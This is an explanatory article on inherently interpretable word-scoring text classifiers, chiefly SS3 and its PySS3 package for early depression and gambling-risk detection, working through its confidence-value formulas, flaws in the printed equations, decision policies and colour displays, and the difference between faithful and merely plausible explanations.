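# Text classifiers that explain decisions through per-word confidence values, and how far the explanations can be trusted

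## What is an inherently interpretable text classifier, and what makes an explanation faithful?

A text classifier is a program that assigns documents to categories. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a film review as positive or negative. Some classifiers give each word a number for each category, combine the numbers into a decision, and show the user the same numbers as the reason for it. Researchers call these classifiers inherently interpretable because their computation serves as their explanation.

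In *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection*, Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019) apply their classifier, SS3, to the posts of one Reddit user, subject 9579. SS3 processed the posts in order and kept a running total for each of two categories, depressed and not depressed. Under the simplest rule the paper considers, SS3 flags a user as soon as the depression total overtakes the other, which happened after the 66th post. The paper also displays the user's history, with each post coloured in proportion to its value for depression. Post 60, in which the user mentions seeing a therapist and having felt "really depressed", is broken down into sentences and then words, coloured in the same way.

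A psychologist looking at this display wants to know why the program flagged the user and whether the reason is good enough to act on.

Burdisso and his co-authors designed SS3 for early detection of risks such as depression in streams of social media posts. Such a classifier has to update its totals with each new post, determine when it has processed enough text, and explain decisions that may affect someone's life. They meant SS3 to flag people for mental health professionals to examine, not to diagnose anyone on its own.

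### Scoring a text by its words

The program calculates the word values from training documents, which are texts already labeled with the correct category. SS3 calculates them from word frequency, the number of times each word occurs in the training documents of each category.

Most programs of this type treat a text as a bag of words, which means they count each word and ignore the order. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), reduces a short film review to a list of word counts, including six for "it", five for "I", and one each for "love" and "recommend". Ignoring the order can obscure negation, since "I really like this movie" and "I didn't like this movie" both contribute the word "like". A common fix is to attach a prefix to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "like" after "didn't" becomes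 a different word with its own value. The 2019 version of SS3 also treats each post as a bag of words, which Burdisso and colleagues list among its limitations. For example, Post 60 contains the phrase "kill myself", but SS3 can only assign values to "kill" and "myself" separately.

Stop words are very frequent words, such as "the" and "a", that appear in every category and so carry little information about any of them. Some systems delete them, using either a ready-made list or the 10 to 100 most frequent words in the training documents. Jurafsky and Martin report that deleting them doesn't improve performance in most applications, and that developers more commonly keep them. Stop words also matter when the values serve as the explanation, because showing every "the" and "of" in strong colour would make it harder for readers to find the words they are looking for. The SS3 formula pushes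 the values of stop words close to zero.

The simplest way to get from words to a decision is to add. For each category the program sums the values of the words in the text, and the category with the highest total wins. Classifiers that add up contributions like this are called linear. A miniature case from the same chapter shows the arithmetic. The training documents are five one-line film reviews, three negative and two positive, and the text to classify is "predictable with no fun". The method is naive Bayes, which estimates how probable each word is in each category, after adding one to every count so that no probability is zero. The chapter multiplies the probabilities; taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the contribution of each word is then the difference between its two logarithms:

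| Part of the score | Contribution towards "negative" |
|---|---|
| Starting score (three of the five training reviews are negative) | +0.41 |
| "predictable" | +0.53 |
| "with" (absent from the training reviews, so ignored) | none |
| "no" | +0.53 |
| "fun" | −0.85 |
| Total | +0.62 |

The program labels the review negative, by a margin of 0.62. Anyone can check the result by hand and see what would have changed it. A second "fun" in the text would have brought the total to −0.23 and made the label positive.

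### Explanations from inside and outside the model

A classifier like this needs no separate method to explain its decisions, because it can display the same numbers it added to reach them. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a method intrinsic, their word for inherent, if its interpretable components are part of the computation itself, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Word values in an additive classifier meet this criterion. For example, halving the value of "therapist" for depression would lower the depression total of every user who had written that word.

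A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied after the model has made its prediction. Large neural networks usually need one because nothing inside them corresponds neatly to the contribution of a single word. Two widely used post-hoc methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), removes random selections of words from the text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), credits each word with its average effect on the expected output, taken over every order in which the words could be revealed.

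Both methods give the user a second, simpler model in place of the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the second model can reproduce the first model's predictions and still be wrong about how the first model made them. She gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but race correlates with both in the data. An explanatory model could therefore match the predictions rather well with a rule based on race, and a defendant would receive a reason that played no part in the calculation. Rudin recommends using models that provide their own explanations, at least where the stakes are high. Lundberg and Lee agree in the case of simple models, writing that the best explanation of a simple model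 is the model itself. Researchers disagree about whether simplicity is enough to make an explanation accurate.

"Inherently interpretable" describes where an explanation comes from, not whether a person can understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of words contribute to a prediction, users cannot be expected to comprehend it, even if they can inspect every weight. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and that no all-purpose definition exists. An explanation covering a Reddit history of several hundred posts is harder to take in than one covering five one-line reviews, which is one reason to use a display where the reader starts with whole posts and opens only the ones that matter.

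Inherently interpretable models long seemed too weak for difficult language tasks, and the literature assumed that making a model transparent would make it perform worse. That has begun to change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts. The contributions from this layer add up exactly to the score of each candidate output, although part of the sum comes from a remainder that no named concept covers. On standard benchmarks, the model scores within roughly 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Additive explanations are therefore no longer limited to programs that count words, though those are still the programs whose explanations a reader can follow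 from beginning to end.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a word-scoring classifier, that process is its computation. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

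An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. For example, a component added to a classifier might learn from human-written justifications to write a sentence or two justifying each decision. Its output will sound sensible because the training rewarded that, but nothing in the training ties the output to how the classifier reached its decision. In a depression classifier, such a component might attribute a flag to the user's mentions of therapy and low mood when words from posts about a game pushed the total over the threshold.

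A reader therefore cannot test faithfulness by judging whether an explanation looks reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. In Post 60, for example, colour on words about therapy and depression would convince almost anyone, whatever the program had done with those words.

In their view, high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst combination. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation to be the model's actual grounds. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes the same danger for legal document classifiers, where an unfaithful explanation can look like principled reasoning and conceal a biased or arbitrary pattern. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent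 AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, still group the ways of evaluating explanations under plausibility and faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation that approximates a model leaves something out, so it will disagree with the model on some input, and nearly every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. The full table of contributions for the film review leaves nothing out, but a display that keeps only the ten words with the highest contributions, or turns the numbers into shades of green, is an approximation.

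### Three questions in one word

Whether to trust an explanation involves three separate questions: whether the display matches the computation, whether the evidence the classifier has learned is sound, and whether people draw the right conclusions from what they see. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make a similar division in *Interpretable machine learning*, separating how well an explanation captures what a model has learned, how well the model captures the real relationships in the data, and whether the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

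An explanation is faithful if the display matches the computation, and even an additive classifier's display can fall short of this. In the film review, the starting score supplied 0.41 of the final margin of 0.62. A display that coloured only "predictable", "no" and "fun" would be correct about each word but would omit about two thirds of the margin.

An explanation can accurately report that a classifier relies on bad evidence, so a faithful explanation does not mean the evidence is sound. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. LIME then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the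 atheism category. The test score did not reveal this problem because the held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same quirks. LIME's explanation was faithful enough to expose the fault, which a merely plausible explanation would have hidden.

The same worry applies to SS3, in a milder form. Among the hundred words with the highest values for depression, Burdisso and colleagues found a group from the video game Dota, including "Mana" and "Gank". They left the interpretation to future work with mental health professionals. Heavy gaming may go along with depression, or a few of the depressed users in the training data may have happened to play Dota, and the colouring would look the same in either case.

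An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept the right answers more often and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about how the classifier works.

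A person can also misread a perfectly accurate display. Burdisso and colleagues publish curves of the running totals over time but warn against reading them as a record of a user's mood, because the curves only show how evidence from words adds up. They also ask readers to take "depressed" as "possibly diagnosed with depression", since the label rests on what users had written about themselves. A psychologist would be wrong to take the deep colour on post 60 as a measure of how ill its writer was, even if every shade matched the program's arithmetic.

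## How does SS3 turn word counts into confidence values?

For each category, SS3 keeps a dictionary of the words in that category's training documents and the number of times each word occurs. Training only updates these counts and adds new words, so SS3 can discard the documents afterwards and can learn from new documents, or add a new category, without retraining from scratch.

From these counts, Burdisso and colleagues calculate a global value (gv) for each word in each category. It is a number between 0 and 1, which they describe as the degree of confidence that the word belongs exclusively to the category. Three factors multiply to give it:

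gv = lv × sg × sn

The local value (lv) measures how frequent a word is within the category. The significance factor (sg) should be high when the word is much more frequent there than in other categories. The sanction factor (sn) lowers the value of a word that is significant to several categories. The developer adjusts these factors through the settings σ (smoothness), λ (significance) and ρ (sanction). SS3 is named after the three S's.

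### Local value

The local value compares a word with the most frequent word in the same category:

lv = (count of the word in the category ÷ highest count in the category)^σ

Suppose the categories are food, tech and business, and the most frequent word in each occurs 10,000 times. "Bread" occurs 2,500 times in the food documents, 4 times in tech and 25 times in business. With σ set to 0.5, SS3 takes the square root of each count divided by 10,000, so the local values of "bread" are 0.50, 0.02 and 0.05.

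Dividing by the highest count makes categories of different sizes comparable, because the top word always gets 1. This works only if very frequent words make up a similar share of every category, an assumption Burdisso and colleagues state in a footnote. If the top word made up 5 per cent of one category and 4 per cent of another, a word would have to be 25 per cent more frequent in the first category to get the same local value in both. This could matter for detecting depression, because the paper cites research in which depressed students used words like "I" and "me" more often than other students, and "I" may well be the most frequent word in personal posts.

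The setting σ controls how much raw frequency counts. In any large collection of text a few words are enormously more frequent than the rest, and with σ at 1 they would dwarf everything else. Lowering σ narrows the gap, as these local values show for a category whose top word occurs 10,000 times:

| Occurrences | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
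| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Burdisso and colleagues recommend a σ of about 0.5. The lower setting of 0.32 comes from a tutorial for their software package, PySS3, where it gave the best accuracy in sorting short texts into eight topics.

### Significance factor

With local values alone, "the" would be among the strongest words in every category. The significance factor is meant to prevent this. It should be close to 1 when a word's local value in one category is much higher than its values in most others, and close to 0 when all its local values are similar.

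To decide what counts as "well above", SS3 measures how spread out the word's local values are. It finds their median, lists how far each value is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Statisticians call the result the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The equation is:

sg = ½ × tanh(4 × (lv − median) ÷ (λ × MAD) − 2) + ½

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and multiplying it by one half and then adding one half rescales it to run from 0 to 1. A local value equal to the median gives a significance of 0.018, one that exceeds the median by λ × MAD gives 0.982, and one halfway between gives 0.5. With a higher λ, a word's local value must therefore exceed the median by more before the word counts as significant.

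For "bread", the median local value is 0.05, which is the value for business. The local values differ from the median by 0.45 for food, 0.03 for tech and 0 for business, so the MAD is 0.03. With λ set to 1, the significance is practically 1 for food, because its local value exceeds the median by 15 times the MAD. The significance is 0.018 for business and almost exactly 0 for tech.

### Sanction factor and global value

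The sanction factor for a category depends on the word's significance to all the other categories:

sn = (1 − sum of sg over the other categories ÷ number of other categories)^ρ

If the word is not significant to any other category, the factor is 1, leaving the global value unchanged. The factor shrinks as the word becomes significant to more categories. Raising ρ makes the reduction steeper, and the paper suggests starting with ρ at about 1.

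The table adds a second word, "apple", which occurs 900 times in food, 1,600 times in tech and 100 times in business. The settings are σ = 0.5 and λ = ρ = 1.

| Word and category | Count | lv | sg | sn | gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bread", food | 2,500 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| "bread", tech | 4 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.491 | 0.000 |
| "bread", business | 25 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
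| "apple", food | 900 | 0.30 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.003 |
| "apple", tech | 1,600 | 0.40 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.389 |
| "apple", business | 100 | 0.10 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The values for "bread" look sensible, but those for "apple" are harder to defend. More than a third of the occurrences of "apple" are in food documents, yet its confidence value for food is close to zero, and in a recipe for apple pie it would count as evidence for tech.

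Global values also need careful reading because they mix how distinctive a word is with how common it is. Both sg and sn are at most 1, so a word's global value can never exceed its local value, however exclusively it belongs to a category. Suppose "sourdough" occurs 25 times in food, once in business and never in tech. It belongs to food almost as exclusively as "bread" does, but its global value is 0.05, a tenth of the value for "bread", because it is rarer. A reader who takes the global value as the probability that a word indicates food would badly underrate "sourdough".

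### Why the printed equations let stop words through

Burdisso and colleagues illustrate the formula with "the", which has a local value of 0.92 and a significance of 0.05 in every category. In their example, its global value drops to about 0.04, as the design requires, but the printed equations do not produce that result.

The trouble comes from dividing by the MAD. If all the gaps between a word's local values shrink by the same proportion, the deviation and the MAD shrink together and their ratio stays the same, so the significance factor does not depend on the absolute size of the gaps. For example, "of" occurs 6,400 times in food, 6,241 in tech and 6,084 in business, which gives it nearly equal local values of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. The median is 0.79 and the MAD is 0.01, so the value for food is exactly one MAD above the median. Its significance to food is 0.982 and its global value is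 0.78, well above the 0.50 that "bread" gets.

With two categories, the arithmetic is simpler still. Call the higher local value a and the lower one b. The median is halfway between them, so each lies (a − b) ÷ 2 from it, and the MAD is also (a − b) ÷ 2. The gap cancels. At λ = 1, every word gets a significance of 0.982 in the category where its local value is higher and 0.000006 in the other, whatever the gap. The sanction factor in the stronger category is practically 1, which leaves this:

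gv in the stronger category ≈ 0.98 × lv

gv in the weaker category ≈ 0

The depression classifier is one such case. Suppose each category's top word occurs 10,000 times, and some other word occurs 2,500 times among depressed users and 2,499 times among the rest. Its global value is 0.49 for depression and almost zero for the other category. Two more occurrences among the non-depressed users would shift the entire 0.49 to the other category. Within each category, the words with the highest global values are the most frequent ones, the weakness that Burdisso and colleagues criticise in naive Bayes.

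Changing λ does not help with two categories, because it multiplies the values of all words in their stronger category by the same number. The paper suggests a λ of about 4.45, three times 1.4826, because 1.4826 times the MAD approximates the standard deviation when values follow a normal distribution. A word would then have to deviate by three standard deviations. However, two or three local values can hardly be said to follow a normal distribution. With two categories, this λ gives every word a significance of about 0.10 in its stronger category, and "of" still outranks "bread" wherever both fall in the same category.

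With three categories, the middle local value is the median. Its distance from the median is zero, so the middle category gets a significance of 0.018 whatever λ is. This is why "apple" loses its value for food. The MAD is the smaller of the gaps between the middle value and the other two. The highest value is therefore at least one MAD above the median, and at λ = 1 its significance is at least 0.982.

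A larger λ does make a difference here, though not a reliable one. The next table gives global values in each word's strongest category, with σ = 0.5 and ρ = 1. It includes "to", with counts of 6,400, 6,100 and 6,084:

| Word | Local values (food, tech, business) | gv at λ = 1 | gv at λ = 4.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bread" | 0.50, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| "apple" | 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
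| "of" | 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| "to" | 0.800, 0.781, 0.780 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The stricter setting lowers "of" to 0.08 but reduces "apple" to half of that. It leaves "to" at its full value because the two lower values of "to" are close together, which makes the MAD tiny. A difference of 0.02 is then very large by comparison.

The problem remains with more categories. More than half of a word's local values are always at least as close to the median as the highest one is, so the MAD is never larger than the distance between the highest value and the median. At λ = 1, every word with a MAD above zero therefore has a significance of at least 0.98 in at least one category.

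The sanction factor does not catch these words either. It is meant to fall to zero when a word is significant to nearly all categories, but no word can be, because a word can be above its median in at most half of them. With three categories and ρ = 1, the sanction factor in a word's strongest category never drops below 0.98. The paper's example with food, tech and business gives "apple" a sanction factor of 0.6 for tech, which the printed equations cannot produce at that setting. The paper presents these figures only as an illustration, so they show what the formula was supposed to do.

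### When the spread is zero

The equation for sg also fails when more than half of a word's local values are identical, because the MAD is then zero and the equation divides by it.

With two categories, this happens only when a word's local value is the same in both. The most frequent word is likely to be one such word. If "the" is the most frequent word in both categories, its local value is 1 in each, and the equation becomes zero divided by zero.

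With three categories, it happens whenever two local values are equal, which includes every word that occurs in only one category. Such words should be the best evidence available. If "sourdough" occurred 25 times in food and nowhere else, its local values would be 0.05, 0 and 0, and the printed formula would give it no significance. With eight categories, the formula fails for any word missing from five or more of them, which must include much of any specialised vocabulary.

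The 2019 paper gives no rule for handling these words, though a program needs one. A minimum spread would deal with both this fault and the one affecting stop words, but the paper doesn't mention one. For example, if λ × MAD could never fall below 0.1, the significance of "of" to food would be 0.04, close to the paper's figure for "the", while "bread" would keep its significance of 1.

### What the PySS3 package computes

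Most people who use SS3 today will use it through the PySS3 package. *PySS3* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) says the package contains the "plain-vanilla" classifier and several variants, and restates the product lv × sg × sn in words. It defines the significance factor as before, close to 0 when the local values are close to each other.

PySS3's documentation lists two options for computing significance, the plain "vanilla" version and the default, "xai", a common abbreviation for explainable AI. PySS3 then applies a "final transformation" to the global value to produce the confidence value (cv), which it displays and uses for classification. The options for this step are "gv", "norm_gv" and the default, "norm_gv_xai". The documentation gives no formulas for the variants, and an older version names the significance setting after the sanction factor, sn, instead of the significance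 factor.

The results above therefore apply only to the printed equations. They don't show that PySS3 gives "of" a high value, and several details suggest that PySS3 computes something different from those equations.

PySS3 has a function that lists the stop words it has recognised, which it defines as words whose significance is below 0.01 in every category. Under the printed equation, unless the MAD is zero, a word's significance in its strongest category is always above 0.018, for any λ and any number of categories, so the function would return almost nothing.

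A tutorial on film reviews provides a weaker clue. PySS3 tried 216 combinations of settings for classifying reviews as positive or negative. Several combinations tied for the best accuracy, and the search reported the lowest ρ it had tried. The tutorial explains that ρ, the sanction setting, has little effect with only two categories, as the printed equations also imply. Under those equations λ should have made almost no difference either, so one would expect the search to report the lowest λ too, which was 0.1. It reported 0.48, both on the test reviews and in a second search on the training reviews.

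The results of the depression experiment are also hard to reconcile with the equations. With two categories, the hundred words with the highest global values for depression should all be among the words that depressed users wrote most often. Yet the hundred included the Dota term "Gank", and those users would have had to write a remarkable amount about the game for it to rank alongside words like "my" and "to". The experiment's program probably used a different calculation, perhaps an early form of the later variants.

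A reader of the 2019 paper therefore cannot reproduce by hand the numbers that PySS3 displays, although being able to do so is one of the main attractions of a model built from word counts. None of this makes SS3 a bad classifier. Someone auditing a trained model can still use PySS3 to print any word's count, lv, sg, sn, gv and cv. Printing these for "of" and "the" would quickly show how that model treats stop words, even without the formula behind the variants.

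The choice of settings also affects what the user sees:

| Origin of the settings | σ | λ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in the 2019 paper | about 0.5 | about 4.45 | about 1 |
| PySS3 defaults | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best for film reviews (two categories) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Best for topics (eight categories) | 0.32 | 1.62 | 2.55 |

The default λ is about a ninth of the one the paper suggests, and neither tutorial's search included a value above 2. Both searches selected settings for accuracy, without checking whether the resulting confidence values explain decisions better. In the topic tutorial, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but the settings were chosen and scored on the same test documents, so some of the gain may not carry over to new texts. Under the printed equations, changing from σ = 0.5 and λ = ρ = 1 to the topic tutorial's settings would raise the value of "bread" for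 food from 0.50 to 0.63 with the same word counts. Confidence values can therefore be compared within one model, but not between models with different settings.

### Rare words

SS3 gives no margin of error for either the global value or the confidence value. If a word occurs 4 times in a category whose top word occurs 10,000 times, its local value at σ = 0.5 is 0.02. A count that small depends heavily on chance. Even if the occurrences were independent, a count of 4 would be compatible with an expected count from about 1 to about 10, and so with local values from 0.01 to 0.03. For a word that occurs 2,500 times, the same calculation gives a range of 0.49 to 0.51.

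Chance also affects which category the word ends up in. If a word is equally likely to appear in either of two categories of equal size and occurs five times in the training documents, one category will always have more occurrences. The split will be 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in more than a third of such cases. The printed formula for two categories gives the word's whole value to the category with three occurrences whether the split is 3 to 2 or 3 to 0.

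The problem grows when one category is much smaller than the other. The training data for the depression experiment contained posts by 83 depressed users and 403 others. Multiplying the number of posts by their average length gives roughly 850,000 words from the depressed users and 5.6 million from the rest. If the most frequent word makes up the same share of both, a word used once by the depressed users gets a higher local value there than a word used six times by the others gets in their category. One depressed user writing an unusual word once could therefore be enough to link that word to depression.

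Each of these values is small, but a long history of posts contains many rare words, and SS3 normally adds the values up. Their combined effect depends heavily on σ. If σ is 1 and other factors are equal, 2,500 words seen once each are needed to match one word seen 2,500 times. At σ = 0.5, 50 are needed, and at 0.32, only 13. A lower σ keeps frequent words from outweighing useful ones, but it also gives more weight to words for which the training data provide very little evidence.

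A fourth setting in the package, α, partly remedies this by making the classifier ignore words below a minimum confidence value. *The SS3 Classification Model*, PySS3's guide to the method, gives the default as 0, which excludes no words, and recommends trying higher values for early detection tasks. Under the printed equations, with two categories, σ = 0.5, λ = 1 and a top count of 10,000, an α of 0.1 would exclude every word with fewer than 104 occurrences in its stronger category. This removes the least certain values, but also rare words that do indicate the category.

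A high count can also be weak evidence, because SS3 counts occurrences rather than people. A word that one depressed user wrote 80 times gets the same value as a word that 80 of the 83 depressed users wrote once each. The first word may reflect only one person's hobby, but no setting of α would give the two words different values.

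## How do word values become a decision, and what is the user shown?

SS3 uses each word's confidence value for each category to choose one label for a document, in two phases. First it splits the document into paragraphs, the paragraphs into sentences and the sentences into words. Then it combines the word values into values for each sentence, then for each paragraph, and finally for the document.

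At every level, a block of text has one value per category. Burdisso and colleagues call this list of values the block's confidence vector. They merge several vectors into one with what they call a summary operator, which can be addition, the maximum, the average or any other function that does this. A developer can choose a different operator for each level. A decision policy then turns the document's vector into a label.

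### From sentences to a document

The 2019 paper demonstrates this on a document of two sentences. The first is "Apple was developed with a Web Browser that didn't support cookies", and the second reports that the company took the product off the market. The paper adds the two sentence vectors. The last two rows show what the maximum and the average would give instead:

| | Travel | Technology | Business | Food |
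|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.1 | 3.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second sentence | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Document, by addition | 0.15 | 3.65 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Document, by maximum | 0.1 | 3.45 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Document, by average | 0.075 | 1.825 | 1.0 | 0.075 |

The figures are invented. Elsewhere the same paper gives "apple" a value of 0.75 for food, which is higher than the food value of the entire first sentence here. The figures do show that sentence values are not probabilities. A single word's global value cannot exceed 1, so at least four words contributed to the 3.45 for technology, and when word values are added, the total keeps growing as the text gets longer.

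Technology comes first under all three operators, but they can rank the categories differently. Suppose the document had a third sentence with the same values as the second. Addition would put business first, with 3.90 to technology's 3.85. Averaging would keep that order because it divides both totals by three. The maximum would still put technology first, with 3.45 to business's 1.9, because it ignores repeated evidence. Choosing an operator therefore means deciding whether many sentences with weak evidence should outweigh one with strong evidence.

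Burdisso and his co-authors used addition at every level in the depression experiment, and PySS3 does the same by default. The document's value is then the sum of its words' values, so the division into paragraphs and sentences affects only the display, not the label. For example, PySS3 normally ends a sentence at every full stop, so it would split a sentence after "Dr.", but the document's total would stay the same.

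### From a vector to a label

The simplest policy picks the category with the highest value. In an example from PySS3's documentation, the headline "Liverpool CEO Peter Moore on Building a Global Fanbase" gets the label business, or both business and sports when the developer allows several labels.

To decide how many labels to return, PySS3 sorts the categories by value and splits the list in two with k-means clustering, which looks for groups whose members lie close to their group's average. The categories in the higher group become the labels. The Apple document's values are 3.65, 2.0, 0.15 and 0.15, so the tightest grouping puts technology and business together. Burdisso and colleagues also give the document both labels, because business is "close enough" to technology.

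If business had scored 1.7, the tightest grouping would have left technology on its own, and business would have lost its label. If technology had also scored 3.0 instead of 3.65, business would have kept its label at the same score. Words that count towards one category can therefore change whether another category is assigned.

Sometimes SS3 cannot classify a document, for instance because none of its words occurred in the training documents. If PySS3 has to return a single label, it then assigns the most probable category by default, though a developer can make it return "unknown" instead. No words in the document contributed to a label assigned this way, so PySS3 has none to colour as an explanation.

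### Posts that arrive one at a time

For a stream of posts, SS3 keeps a running vector for each user. When a new post arrives, SS3 calculates that post's vector and adds it to the running one. The result is the same as reprocessing the user's whole history, because adding to a sum doesn't require its earlier terms. SS3 can update a maximum the same way, and an average if it also stores the number of vectors added. It could not update a median this way, because finding a median requires all the earlier values.

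A depression classifier of this kind keeps two running totals per user, so it processes each post only once, or 600 posts for a history of 600. A classifier that rebuilds its input from the whole history after each new post processes 1 + 2 + … + 600, or 180,300. Burdisso and colleagues timed both approaches on their 401 test users. SS3 took 3.7 minutes, while a support vector machine, a standard classifier whose input they rebuilt each time, took 73.9 minutes. The comparison somewhat favors SS3, because some other classifiers don't have to rebuild their input either. For example, logistic regression on plain word counts also adds up one weight per word, so it could keep a running total too.

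If SS3 is trained on new documents, its word values change and the running totals it stored earlier are no longer exact. Updating those totals would require reprocessing the posts.

### When to flag a user

When posts arrive one at a time, the policy also needs a rule for when there is enough evidence to decide. The simplest policy, which flags a user as soon as the depression total exceeds the total for the other category, sets no minimum amount of evidence. If SS3 checked after every post, a first post worth 0.02 for depression and 0.01 for the other category would be enough to flag the user.

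The flag is also final at eRisk, a yearly evaluation campaign on detecting health risks early from people's online posts, where much of the work on SS3 took place. Loyola, Burdisso and colleagues (2021) explain in *UNSL at eRisk 2021* that the campaign disregards any later decision about a user whom a system has already flagged. They required some of their other classifiers to process at least 3 or 10 posts before raising an alarm.

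The simple policy can also miss people. Subject 1914, whom the dataset labels as depressed, started with a higher total for "not depressed". The depression total later came very close but never overtook it. To catch such cases, Burdisso and colleagues added a second rule. Their experiment delivered each user's history in ten chunks, and the rule flags a user when one chunk adds more than four times as much to the depression total as to the "not depressed" total. Subject 1914's eighth chunk had a ratio of about 11, so SS3 flagged the user at that point.

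Across the test users, the extra rule raised recall (the share of depressed users the classifier finds) from 0.63 to 0.69. Precision (the share of flagged users who are depressed) stayed at 0.44.

The rule depends only on the ratio, so tiny changes can trigger it. If a chunk adds 0.01 to the "not depressed" total, adding 0.05 to the depression total is enough to flag the user. Burdisso and colleagues found a user whom SS3 had wrongly flagged for this reason. Around the 60th post, the depression total had grown about five times as fast as the other, but by less than 1 in all. They suggest requiring a minimum change, such as 1, before the rule applies.

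A psychologist would need to know which rule led to the flag. If one total overtook the other, every post so far contributed to the result. The four-times rule depends only on the words in one chunk, so strong colours elsewhere in the history played no part in a flag it produced.

Loyola and colleagues went a step further and made each decision depend on other users. They calculate a score for each user by adding up the values of all the user's words for the at-risk category and subtracting their values for the other category. The policy flags a user whose score is above this threshold:

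threshold = median of all users' scores + γ × MAD of all users' scores

The MAD is the same measure of spread that SS3 uses for significance, and γ is an adjustable setting. Raising γ should make the flags more precise but miss more people at risk. Suppose five users have scores of −10, −6, −4, −2 and 3. The median is −4 and the MAD is 2. With γ at 2, the threshold is 0, and the policy flags only the user with a score of 3. With γ at 0.5, the threshold is −3, so the policy also flags the user at −2, even though that user's words contain more evidence against risk than for it.

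The word values alone no longer explain such a decision. The same posts can lead to a flag in one group of users but not in another, and colouring the posts would not show why.

*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2025) used this policy to separate users at high risk of a gambling disorder from those at low risk, based on their Spanish messages on Telegram and Twitch. Its SS3 system came second among 38 entries. The system divided each running total by the number of posts so far, so that users didn't score higher just for posting more. It then applied the softmax function, which turns the two averages into shares that add up to 1. A user whose posts average 0.6 for high risk and 0.4 for low risk gets a high-risk score of 0.55.

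SS3 correctly flagged one high-risk user in the seventh round of posts, even though the user's scores stayed close to 0.5. The policy only compares a user's score with the scores of other users, so a score near 0.5 does not mean a roughly even chance that the user is at risk.

### What the display shows

Since every block of text has its own vector, a program can colour each block by its value for a category. Burdisso and colleagues' display for subject 9579 starts with a list showing only the opening words of each post. The posts around number 60 include advice to someone who needs a lawyer, a post headed "My Wife Wants a Divorce" and a question about which characters to use in a game. A psychologist can scan the list for the most darkly coloured posts instead of reading several hundred, then examine the sentences and words of a single post.

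When word values are added, the shade of a block depends on its length as well as its content. Twenty words with a value of 0.05 each give a sentence the same total as one word with a value of 1. A long, rambling post can therefore look as dark as a short, desperate one, and the reader has to look at the individual words to tell them apart.

PySS3 includes an interactive version of the display called Live Test. Burdisso and colleagues describe a screen that lists the test documents by category and marks each one the model misclassified with an exclamation mark. Users can colour paragraphs, sentences or words, and can show several categories at once in different colours. In their example, the second sentence of a document is in the colour for sports, the text from "Meanwhile" onwards is in the colour for technology, and the words "investment" and "engage" are in green, the colour for business.

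Users can also edit a document or type in a new one, which is more informative than looking at the colours alone. Someone who suspects that the model relies on one word can delete it and see whether the label changes.

Thompson and Errecalde use a similar display, with a running total below the words. In one sentence, the writer describes spending hours on the trading platform BingX trying to win back the previous day's losses. "BingX", "rebote" (rebound) and "divergencia" (divergence) count towards high risk, and the total rises especially after "BingX". Less intuitively, "durante" (during) also counts towards high risk, while "jugué" (I played) counts slightly towards low risk. They trained this model on character trigrams (strings of three characters), so each word's shade presumably combines the values of several trigrams.

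### Extracting fragments

A coloured page is hard to paste into a report or pass to another program. PySS3 therefore has a function, extract_insight, which returns pieces of the text with their confidence values, highest first. By default it uses the category SS3 assigned, but the user can name any other. It leaves out pieces with a value below 0.01. It includes the three words on each side of every word it selects, whatever their own values, and merges pieces that overlap.

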